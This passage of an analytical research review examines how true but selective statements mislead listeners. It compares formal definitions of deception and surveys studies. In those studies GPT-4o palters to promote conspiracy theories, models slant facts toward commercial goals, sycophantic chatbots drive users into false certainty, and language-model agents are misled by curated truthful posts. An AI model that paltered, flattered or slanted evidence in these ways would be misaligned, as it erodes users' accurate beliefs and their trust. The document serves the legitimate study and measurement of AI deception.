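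A behavioural definition of belief is still practical, because researchers can apply it to an AI system without settling whether the system has beliefs in any deeper sense. Sahbane and colleagues use this definition to compare two ways of preventing deception. One, the path-specific method, cuts the link between the speaker's message and the target's decision during training. The other, shielding, checks each new policy against the definition and rejects any that would deceive the target in some situation.

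Both methods worked in the game with the attacker. In the other game, the speaker sees a number (0, 1 or 2) that the target has to guess, and the speaker's reward depends on the guess. One time in ten, a particular wrong guess would earn the speaker more than the right one. The speaker learned to report the number truthfully with shielding, but it learned nothing with the link cut, because influencing the target was its only way to earn a reward.

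Cutting the link is worse for the target than leaving the deceptive speaker alone. If the target knows that the speaker misreports one time in ten, its average Brier score is 0.18, compared with 0.667 when the messages carry no information. Shielding avoids this loss of accuracy, but it requires knowing how the target will respond to each message. Sahbane and colleagues fix that response in advance.

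### A listener who trusts each stated fact

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a listener who assigns a probability to each of several yes-or-no facts. The speaker can tell the truth about a fact, lie about it or leave it out. The listener assumes that when the speaker mentions a fact, he tells the truth with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and she infers nothing from omissions. If ε is 0.05 and she thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, her estimate rises to 95% when the seller says it has one. If she starts at 20%, it rises to 83%. In Grünwald and Halpern's terms, she assumes coarsening at random, because she thinks the seller's choice of which facts to mention doesn't depend on whether the answers are yes or no.

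Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by how much further from the truth the conversation leaves her:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of the speaker's turns

The distance is the gap between the listener's probability for each fact and the truth (1 if the fact holds, 0 if it doesn't), added up over all the facts.

One of their scenarios is about a house with a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. Suppose the seller truthfully mentions the garage in one turn and the basement in another, and says nothing about the rest. The table compares three buyers who start at 50% on all five features and end at 95% on the two he mentions.

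| How the buyer treats the unmentioned features | Her probability that each is good | Distance from the truth (2.50 at the start) | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws no inference | 50% | 1.60 | −0.45 |
| Thinks sellers mention 90% of good features and no bad ones | 9% | 0.37 | −1.06 |
| Thinks a house with a garage and a basement probably has the rest | 90% | 2.80 | +0.15 |

The seller has misled only the buyer who generalised from the garage and the basement. If the buyer draws no inferences, a seller who never lies can't score above zero for deception, however selective he is, because each true statement brings her closer to the truth and each omission leaves her beliefs unchanged. A definition that assumes such a listener therefore covers lies but not cherry-picking, omission or implicature.

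Abdulhai and colleagues discuss this gap themselves. A buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may infer that it also has many bedrooms, and go to see a house that lacks them. A lie can also help her if a seller falsely calls a small house with many bedrooms big, since she may then infer the right number of bedrooms. They left such connections between features out of their experiments because including them would have made it hard for human annotators to judge deception reliably.

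The measure also uses plain distance, which isn't a proper scoring rule. This doesn't affect the result for a single yes-or-no fact, but it can change the result for an average. When the face-value listener sees the best of ten balls, her average squared error rises, but her average distance from the truth falls from 0.500 to 0.453. Even with the best of fifty, her distance is just below 0.500. The measure therefore shows no harm, because plain distance penalises her confident mistakes about yellow urns too lightly.

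In their experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues had a language model estimate the listener's beliefs from the conversation, so their scores may reflect inferences that their formal listener wouldn't draw. They compared the scores with ratings from 20 annotators, who rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation with these ratings was 0.788 for belief misalignment, 0.672 for the number of statements that a language model judged deceptive, and 0.609 for the number it judged false.

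The agreement of 0.788 is good, but a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in either direction did nearly as well, at 0.738. Much of the agreement may therefore come from how much the speaker changed the listener's mind, whether or not her beliefs became less accurate. If each conversation counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 is about 0.67 to 0.87. The speakers were free to lie, so the result doesn't show how well the measure would match people's judgements of a speaker who tells only the truth.

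### Deception as an effect of the signal

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on research into animal signals to define deception without referring to intention. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaller. The action must be a rational response to what the receiver now believes, and that belief must differ from the signaller's own.

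The survey distinguishes deception from accidental error by asking whether a signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does. An agent that shows an A whenever it can, because it earns more when the listener believes in red, would pass all three tests, even though the A is real. The first test examines the agent's selection rule, so it doesn't require a model of the listener. The survey's definition of deception does require one, because a response is rational only relative to some model of how the receiver thinks. The survey allows any model of bounded rationality.

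By this definition, the agent can deceive even an informed listener. If it knows the urn is yellow and raises her belief to 60.5% by showing an A, it gains from a belief it doesn't share. The survey also gives Bayesian persuasion as an example of deception, although Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor left the judge more accurate on average.

If deception requires only that the listener's belief differs from the agent's and that the agent benefits, an agent can deceive a listener by leading her to the truth. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks that a red urn is yellow, and benefits from persuading the listener that it is red. The signal is deceptive by this standard, but not under Ward's definition, which requires the listener's belief to be false.

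*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures deception by the loss to a victim who reasons fewer steps ahead than the deceiver. This loss, called regret, is the difference in payoff between the victim's decision and that of an agent who reasons far enough to see through the deceiver. For example, suppose a face-value listener can pay 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if the urn is red. After seeing the best of ten balls, an A, she expects to gain 0.12 and takes the bet. But when the best of ten balls is an A, the urn is red only 60.5% of the time, so she loses 0.095 on average. An informed listener would decline, so the regret is 0.095. At a price of 0.55, both would accept and there would be no regret, even if the urn turned out to be yellow.

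### Where does the update rule come from?

The diagram test for an incentive doesn't need an exact update rule. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage because they can draw conclusions without knowing the quantities involved, but it also means they can't compare how strong different incentives are. To tell whether a message made a listener's beliefs less accurate, we need to know how the listener responds to it.

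The simplest way to represent the listener is to assume a rule for how she updates. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes a listener who averages whatever evidence she sees and ignores how the speakers selected it. It acknowledges that people in experiments, including the one by Farina and colleagues, show some scepticism, but too little.

Researchers can instead fit a rule to human data, but they then have to choose whether to model the average person or individuals. The average answer of 64% after an A from fifty balls fits either kind of model. Suppose a listener needs to be 70% confident to bet on red. If everyone is at 64%, the agent deceives nobody by Ward's definition. But if a third of listeners take the A at face value and the rest adjust fully, the agent deceives that third whenever the urn is yellow.

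In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) found that people's belief changes over a conversation fell into two clusters, so a single updating rule based on the average might fit neither group. Language models given ordinary prompts failed to reproduce these changes. Moore proposes a simulated listener based on a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each message updates.

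Many researchers use a language model to simulate the listener. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain. For three topics, including universal basic income and penalty shootouts, each person rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated their agreement again. Each model then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating, the comments, and a profile of the person's demographics and personality.

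Five of the six models showed no significant bias, but their predictions were wrong by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, was biased and wrong by 0.90. All the models changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. When Pohl and colleagues withheld the first ratings, the predictions became unreliable, and the personal profiles didn't consistently help. Newer models might do better, though the more capable models in this test weren't always more accurate.

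A model that stands in for the listener could get the average shift right and still misjudge how misleading a comment is. Suppose a misleading comment moves one reader in ten by two points and doesn't move the rest. A model that predicts a shift of a fifth of a point for every reader has the right average, but its predictions would suggest that the comment hardly misled anyone.

The amount of deception an evaluator finds can also depend on which model represents the listener. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether replies to online posts would change the view expressed in the post. Their judgments agreed only slightly with the human labels, with some models too resistant to the replies and others too receptive. An evaluator who replaced a resistant model with a receptive one could therefore find more deception even if the speaker said the same things.

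Language models seem better at following a rule they are given. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models could imitate several non-Bayesian rules, including Grether's formula with different weights, but departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt asked for it. They may therefore be useful for simulating a known rule, but the researcher still has to find out which rule people follow.

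A mistake about the rule matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose the agent always shows its best ball, and some listeners are informed while the rest take the ball at face value. With ten balls, listeners lose accuracy on average only if more than about 58% of them take the ball at face value. An evaluator who estimates that share at one-third would conclude that the agent informs its audience, while one who estimates it at two-thirds would conclude that the agent misleads them. With fifty balls, the audience loses accuracy on average if even 1% take the ball at face value, so both evaluators would conclude that the agent misleads them.

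A mistake in the listener's updating rule also affects the behavior of any system trained with that rule. Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as a penalty in training, and their best model scored 0.11 on the measure, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model. If the penalty were based on a listener who infers nothing from omissions, training would teach the system to stop lying but not to stop choosing the most flattering truths.

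## How far do AI systems mislead people with true statements?

AI systems can mislead people with arguments that are mostly true, but few researchers have measured people's beliefs before and after they hear such arguments. In the most direct test so far, researchers instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. People's belief in the theories rose by 4.55 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points when the model could also invent evidence. Most other studies examine the text models write, simulate a listener, or use language models as the listeners.

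### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their confidence again afterward. The typical conversation lasted five or six minutes in the first three studies.

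| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Claims for the theory rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its effect by almost two-thirds when it argued for a theory, but made little difference when it argued against one, perhaps because arguing against a theory had required few falsehoods.

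Part of this reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others for the overall average to be 4.55. On these figures, the changes of side explain a little under half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 points, and less persuasive arguments explain the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the changes of side.

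The three studies recruited their participants separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to the accurate model or the one that could lie. Participants in the third study were also younger, with an average age of 48, compared with 59 in the second. But all three groups changed their beliefs by similar amounts when the model argued against a theory, which suggests they were about equally easy to persuade.

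A fourth study used newer models but again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to support them, and lowered belief by 14 points. These results show that models differ greatly in how readily they mislead, but they do not show how persuasive the newer ones would be if they were limited to accurate claims.

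### Was it paltering?

Costello and colleagues think the accurate model misled people by paltering. It could no longer make up evidence, but it could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

The remaining false claims are an obvious alternative explanation. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, and 5.9% of such claims were false, which works out to about 0.7 false claims per conversation. If these were spread randomly, about half of the conversations would contain at least one, so we can't assume that a typical participant heard only true statements.

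To test whether low-accuracy claims caused the rise in belief, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. In the third study, belief rose by 5.12 points in these 94 conversations, slightly more than in the study as a whole. In the first two studies, it rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter, not much less than the overall averages. If false claims had caused most of the rise, these figures should have been much lower.

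This is useful evidence, but average accuracy can be high even when one influential claim is false. The conversations also differed in ways other than accuracy. A model can support some conspiracy theories with plenty of genuine evidence, such as real cases of government secrecy, and those theories may be easier to argue for both persuasively and accurately.

A language model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. In earlier work, its verdicts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40, so the 5.9% wouldn't include a dubious claim that scored 50.

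The fact-checked claims also included direct assertions of the theory. If the model listed accurate facts about an assassination and then said that the government was behind it, that claim would be a false statement, not a palter. Even without such a statement, a participant might have become more confident because a knowledgeable-sounding AI seemed to endorse the theory. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same accurate facts without the endorsement, or by restoring the missing context and seeing whether the effect disappeared.

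Paltering probably explains much of the rise, because the rise was similar in the most accurate conversations. But the experiment shows only that mostly true arguments misled people, not that entirely true ones did.

If the explanation is right, paltering may also be harder to undo. In the first two studies, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but a fact-checker who goes through a palter claim by claim would find little to rebut.

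### How much accuracy did people lose?

The same automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories false and 2% true, so when belief rose, accuracy nearly always fell. We can't calculate the loss of accuracy from the average rise in belief alone. The calculation requires each person's confidence before and after and a rating of each theory, all of which Costello and colleagues collected.

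Someone who starts 55% confident of a false theory, about the average in the first study, has a squared error (half the Brier score) of 0.303. If her confidence rises by 4.55 percentage points, the error increases to 0.355. If it rises by 11.9 points, the error increases to 0.448.

The average loss could be much larger than this example suggests, because squared error gives more weight to large mistakes. Only people with ratings from 25 to 75 could take part, so the ratings started close together, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the standard deviation afterwards were 25 points, the average squared error on false theories would rise by about 0.10 instead of 0.05. The ratings probably did spread out somewhat. One participant in the second study went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour.

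A full calculation would also need a rule for the 7% of theories that the checker rated neither true nor false, and it would have to treat the ratings as probabilities. A rating of 70 might not mean a 70% chance, because participants here only moved a slider between "definitely false" and "definitely true", whereas the students in the urn experiment earned more by reporting their real beliefs.

### Do models slant the facts when they have a goal?

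GPT-4o had explicit instructions to persuade, but companies are more likely to give a language model an ordinary commercial aim, such as increasing enrolment. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether such aims change how models present a fixed set of facts.

The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each, someone faces a decision, and the model receives three facts for one choice and three against, unlabelled and in random order. It writes one summary with neutral instructions and another in a role, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join an insurance plan. The researchers never tell it to deceive anyone. They then compared the two summaries on five measures.

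| Measure | What it compares | Average change when the model has a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of unfavourable ones | +0.006 |
| Emphasis | Share of the text about favourable facts, minus share about unfavourable ones | +0.056 |
| Ordering | How often a favourable fact comes before an unfavourable one | +0.106 |
| Specificity | Share of the supplied numbers left out | +0.016 |
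| Framing | Wording, rated from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it) | +0.202 |

The averages cover 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, some with a reasoning mode on. Wording shifted towards the goal in all 12, and ordering shifted significantly in 11. GPT-5.4 Mini changed least overall and DeepSeek v4 with reasoning changed most, but neither larger models nor reasoning models were consistently more neutral. The goal made the most difference in scenarios about the media, workplaces and finance, and almost none in those about law.

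The models included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts when they had a goal, compared with 99.6% when they didn't. However, six short facts fit easily into a summary, so the models didn't need to omit any. A model that has to condense a hundred customer reviews into a paragraph must leave most of them out, like the speaker who can show only three balls of fifty, and its selection might favour its goal much more strongly.

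In the insurance scenario, for example, the enrolment specialist's summary changed a maximum annual cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900". The plan covered treatment outside its network only in listed emergencies, which the summary called an "emergency safety net". The summary also claimed that this restriction kept premiums low, which wasn't among the supplied facts. So even in a test of how models present true facts, some of the slant may come from unsupported claims.

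The measure proposed by Abdulhai and colleagues at least estimates people's beliefs, but Giannouris and colleagues scored texts and didn't measure anyone's beliefs. In their study, a language model rated the wording, and a manual check agreed with 79 of 100 ratings. Two people also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary came from a model with a goal. In the pairs with the researchers' highest scores, they judged that this model's summary gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted 56% of the time, compared with 14% in the pairs with the lowest scores.

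The two people could see all six facts, so they were judging what might mislead someone else. Whether a reader would be misled depends on how she updates. For example, the order of the facts will affect a conservative Bayesian, but not an ordinary Bayesian who sees nothing meaningful in the order. "Just $8,900" suggests that other plans cost more, but a reader who already knows their prices has no reason to draw that conclusion.

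When the researchers also told two of the smaller models to cover every fact without softening or exaggerating any, the shift in wording fell by almost two-thirds, although the models still had the same goal.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can also mislead a user by choosing facts that suit what she already thinks, even if it isn't aiming at any particular conclusion. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated its effects over 100-round conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

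In each round, the simulated user states an opinion, and is more likely to state the one she thinks more probable. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A truthful but sycophantic one picks a fact that supports her opinion if it can. She starts by giving each of the two opinions a 50% chance of being true, and takes every fact at face value.

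Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, and can find a supporting fact 84% of the time when the user states the true opinion and 64% of the time when she states the false one. As long as she is less than about 71% confident of the falsehood, most of the facts she hears will point to the truth. Above that level, most will point to the falsehood, and she will tend to grow more confident of it.

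If the conversation could continue indefinitely, about 15% of such users would at some point become 99% confident of the falsehood, compared with less than 1% of those who talked to an impartial chatbot. Most of the others would become nearly certain of the truth. The average squared error would therefore fall from 0.25, the score for hearing nothing, to about 0.15, whereas with an impartial chatbot it would eventually fall almost to zero. The average log score would get worse without limit, because it so heavily penalises the minority who are confident of the falsehood.

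Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and gradually learns how often. She is much less likely to become confident of a falsehood, but the risk is still higher than with an impartial chatbot if at least 20% of responses are sycophantic. A chatbot that selects true facts misleads her more often than one that makes facts up. The researchers suspect that selection leaves fewer signs for her to notice. These results are consistent with the theorem about informed listeners, which concerns only their average accuracy.

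*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a user grows more confident, without getting any nearer the truth, if an AI chooses examples to fit her hypothesis and she thinks they are a fair sample. Suppose she is trying to find a rule for sequences of three numbers and suspects that each number must be two more than the last. The real rule is only that the numbers increase. If the AI offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, both examples fit her rule as well as the real one, so more like them would never reveal her mistake.

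These models show how true statements could mislead someone over a long conversation, but not how often this happens. Users who developed delusional beliefs after talking to chatbots may also have heard many false statements.

### Summaries and warnings

Studies of AI summaries come closer to everyday use, though they don't always measure accuracy. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw search results with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. Their attitudes, intentions and support for policies were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Because attitudes aren't true or false, these results don't show whether readers ended up with a less accurate picture. Researchers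 could test this by asking readers to estimate something checkable, such as how many people in a thousand suffer a side effect, before and after they read the summary.

A warning might help people allow for selective answers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific version also identified the side the AI had been told to argue for. The paper found some protection against persuasion.

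The specific warning indicates which way listeners should adjust their beliefs, but not how far. Resisting persuasion also doesn't always make listeners more accurate. If the AI happens to be arguing for the truth, a listener who discounts everything it says will learn less.

### When the listener is a language model

Language models now read posts and search results for people, so a model may interpret a misleading selection of true posts before it reaches a person. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models sets of truthful posts that suggested a rumour without stating it as an established fact. The 1,090 rumours concerned six news events. One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him at the scene near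 the start and reported his death, but didn't say who died first.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The rate ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025 and many are small, so the most capable current models may do better.

Asking several copies of a model didn't solve the problem. When five copies read the same posts and voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and the five reports accepted 58% to 70%. Treating five matching reports as independent confirmation would be correlation neglect, because all five came from the same posts.

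Hu and colleagues included unverified rumours as well as false ones, so a model that accepted a rumour could turn out to be right. They also asked each model whether the posts supported the rumour, which isn't quite the same as asking whether it was true, and their main test didn't record what the models believed beforehand. The acceptance rates therefore show how often models drew conclusions that the evidence didn't establish, but we can't use them to calculate a loss of accuracy.

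In a separate test on six smaller models, particular posts did change the models' beliefs. Removing the most influential post from a set reversed a verdict of "true" in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for another post chosen at random. But the effects of individual posts varied similarly in invented scenarios where the posts did establish the conclusion. How strongly a post influences a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the post is misleading.

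Hu and colleagues instead tried a monitor that warns the model when no single post directly establishes the claim, and let the model answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 6 to 29 percentage points. They counted an answer as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on a version of the test with fictional names, and lower on the original. Some of the improvement may reflect greater reluctance to accept any claim. In the original version, the monitor found direct support for only 39% of the true claims, so it could also have led models to doubt correct conclusions.

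## Which listener should decide whether a statement was misleading?

No single choice of listener gives a sensible verdict in every case. If we go by the person who actually heard the statement, an honest speaker can count as misleading because his listener was absurdly suspicious. But a speaker who exploits people who take selected evidence at face value may not count as misleading if we go by an ideal listener. The choice matters a lot in the experiment with truthful posts about rumours, where the most credulous language model accepted more than twice as many of the rumours as the most cautious one. We could conclude from this that the posts were misleading or that the credulous model was a poor reader.

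### Five standards

We could judge a statement by its effect on

- the actual listener, however she happens to update
- the informed listener, who knows the selection rule
- a reasonable or average listener
- the listener as the speaker pictures her
- a range of listeners, counting the worst result.

Three cases from the urn show where these standards disagree. In the first, a selective speaker draws ten balls and shows the best to a face-value listener. In the second, an honest speaker shows a ball picked at random to a listener who believes it is the best of fifty. In the third, the selective speaker shows the best of ten balls to an audience where some people take it at face value and the rest are informed. We call a speaker's policy misleading if it leaves the average squared error above 0.250, which is the error of a listener who hears nothing.

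| Who decides? | Selective speaker, face-value listener | Honest speaker, suspicious listener | Selective speaker, mixed audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual listener | Misleading (0.287) | Misleading (0.344) | Misleading on average if more than 58% take the ball at face value |
| Informed listener | Not misleading (0.198) | Not misleading (0.193) | Not misleading (0.198) |
| Reasonable listener | Misleading if it is reasonable to take the ball at face value | Not misleading, unless her suspicion was reasonable | Misleading if it is reasonable to take the ball at face value |
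| Listener the speaker pictures | Misleading if he expects her to take the ball at face value | Not misleading if he expects her to trust him | Misleading if he expects more than 58% to take the ball at face value |
| Range from face-value to informed | Misleading (0.287) | Not misleading (0.193) | Misleading (0.287) |

The actual listener is the natural choice if we want to know whose beliefs became less accurate. But judging speakers by their actual listeners is unfair to the honest speaker, who could have avoided misleading his listener only by staying silent. Two estate agents who show the same letters to different customers may also get different verdicts, and neither could have known the verdict in advance.

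Using the informed listener as the standard has the opposite fault. No selection rule can lower her average accuracy, so by this test no rule is misleading on average, even if the speaker shows the best of a million balls. We could still find that a particular ball misled her, or that she would have learned more from a random one. But the test assumes that every listener is informed, so it can't catch a speaker who exploits credulous listeners.

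"Reasonable" can describe what people typically do or what we are entitled to expect of them. Listeners in the urn experiment typically made about two-thirds of the adjustment they should have made for selection. We will expect a larger adjustment from a customer if we think she ought to ask how many letters the agent holds, and a smaller one if we think she is entitled to trust the agent.

Counting a statement as misleading if it would mislead any listener in a range protects credulous listeners, but the range has to be limited. For almost any informative message, we can imagine someone who takes it to mean the opposite, as Trofim did on the train to Pinsk, so an unlimited range would make almost every such message misleading. A range from the face-value listener to the informed one works better. It clears the speaker who shows one random ball, because both listeners correctly take the ball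 at face value. It is still lenient towards mild selection, since even the face-value listener gains accuracy when the speaker has only five balls to choose from. It also excludes the suspicious listener by stipulation, so we would have to argue that the speaker isn't responsible for her mistake.

### How many credulous listeners does it take?

In the mixed audience, let f be the share of people who take the ball at face value. With ten balls, the audience's average squared error is

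f × 0.287 + (1 − f) × 0.198

This passes 0.250 when f is about 58%. The log score gives almost the same threshold, 57%.

That threshold averages over red and yellow urns, but the speaker misleads people mainly when the urn is yellow. If we count only yellow urns, the audience loses accuracy once about 4% take the ball at face value, because informed listeners barely gain in those cases and face-value listeners lose heavily. If we compare the best of ten balls with a random ball instead of silence, the audience does worse with the best ball, whatever the mixture of listeners.

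A statement can reduce the audience's average error and still leave some listeners worse off. If a third of the audience takes the ball at face value, the average error falls to 0.228, but that third's error rises to 0.287. The speaker can't easily justify this to them by saying that others learned something.

Replacing the audience with one imaginary listener, whose probability is always the average of everyone's, makes the speaker look better still. If 70% of listeners take the ball at face value, the audience loses accuracy, with an average error of 0.260, but the imaginary listener gains accuracy, with an error of 0.242. Averaging the beliefs first removes the largest mistakes, which count most in squared error. The imaginary listener loses accuracy only if more than 76% of the real listeners take the ball at face value.

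### The listener the speaker has in mind

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines deception partly by what the speaker expects the listener to believe. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, so we can check whether a statement is a lie without knowing anything about the listener.

Let θ be the true state, and let µ(· | m) be the listener's probabilities after message m, according to the speaker's model of her. The message m is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message n, with µ(θ | n) above zero, such that

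µ(· | m) = p × µ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here 0 ≤ p < 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that assigns zero probability to the true state. Her belief after m is therefore a mixture of the belief she could have had after n and one that is completely wrong.

Suppose the urn is yellow, the speaker holds both an A and a D, and he expects a face-value listener. She would give yellow a probability of 18% after seeing the A and 82% after seeing the D. Her belief after the A is a mixture of her belief after the D, with a weight of 22%, and certainty that the urn is red, with a weight of 78%, so showing the A is deceptive by this definition. An informed listener would give yellow 40% after an A and 99% after a B, so the speaker also deceives her if he holds both and shows the A. Sobel accepts that someone who understands the speaker's strategy perfectly can still be deceived on a particular occasion.

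With more than two states, Sobel proves that m is deceptive exactly when some alternative n would have left the listener with different beliefs, and sending m instead of n shrinks the probability of the truth by at least as large a factor as that of any falsehood. Suppose the speaker can either clear Harry or say nothing to the detective who suspects Tom, Dick and Harry, and silence would leave her beliefs unchanged. Clearing Harry isn't deceptive, even though it worsens her Brier score. Staying silent is deceptive, because it leaves her suspecting Harry and makes the probabilities she gives to Tom and Dick lower, by the same factor, than if he had been cleared. If the speaker could also have proved that Tom did it, clearing Harry would be deceptive as well.

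Sobel also gives a stronger definition, which requires that the alternative message would have moved the listener's belief in a straight line from where m left it towards the truth. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two states. With more states, the stronger one is much harder to satisfy, but it is more closely connected to harm, because a strongly deceptive message leaves the listener worse off, whatever her preferences, if the alternative would have changed her best decision.

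Both versions compare a message with what the speaker could have said instead, rather than with what the listener believed beforehand. Sobel objects that if her prior were the baseline, a message could count as deceptive even though she would have believed the same thing whatever the speaker said. In some situations, the speaker also couldn't avoid deceiving her. The honest speaker with a suspicious listener is close to such a situation. If he has only one ball and must show it, he has no alternative message, so he can't deceive her by Sobel's definition.

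The definition is harsher if the honest speaker has ten balls, knows the urn's colour and shows one at random. About 55% of the time, another of his balls would have pointed the listener more strongly towards the truth, so his choice is deceptive under the definition. Sobel describes deception informally as deliberate, but the formula doesn't take account of the speaker's motive. It seems wrong to class this speaker with one who always shows the best ball, even if someone who knows the truth and lets chance decide what to reveal arguably isn't being very honest.

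Judging a statement by the listener the speaker had in mind also creates a loophole if we keep silence as the baseline. An agent may sincerely believe that every customer knows agents show only their best letters. His selection would inform such customers on average, and the more discerning he thinks his customers are, the more selective he can be without counting as misleading. We could ask what he should have believed about them, but that would bring back the reasonable listener as the standard.

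### The reasonable consumer in American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against deceptive advertising. Before 1983, according to a textbook from Lumen Learning, a statement needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive, and a court of appeals had said that the law protected a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Under the narrower test in the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect her choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived.

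An advertiser isn't liable for every misunderstanding. The statement quotes a 1963 decision, according to which a baker can sell pastry made in America as Danish pastry even though a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Similarly, a speaker who honestly reports one ball probably wouldn't be liable if a listener assumed it was the best of fifty.

Other parts of the test protect people who are easily misled. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a practice is deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. If the advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, so it allows for the hopes of terminally ill people and the expertise of doctors. It also presumes that any interpretation the advertiser intended to convey is reasonable. So a speaker who counts on people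 taking his best ball at face value can't easily argue afterwards that they were unreasonable to do so.

In practice, the FTC's reasonable listener is closer to a limited range of listeners than to a single average one. Suppose a third of the audience takes the best of ten balls at face value, and the FTC considers that reasonable. The speaker could be liable for misleading them, even though the audience's beliefs became more accurate overall. But the test doesn't determine whether taking the ball at face value is reasonable. Sobel points out that a reasonable listener could be credulous, fully rational or something in between, and that the verdict will generally depend on which.

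### The average consumer in Europe

Under the European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, national courts consider how a practice would affect an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They use their own judgement to decide how this notional person would react. Article 5(3) sets a different test if a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Courts then consider the average member of that group instead.

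In November 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether the legal concept of the average consumer should reflect what psychologists know about bounded rationality, including cognitive biases. An Italian court had referred the question in a case about Compass Banca, a bank that offered customers a loan and an unrelated, optional insurance policy at the same time (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). Italy's competition authority argued that this framing made the two look inseparable. It wanted a seven-day gap between the contracts and fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

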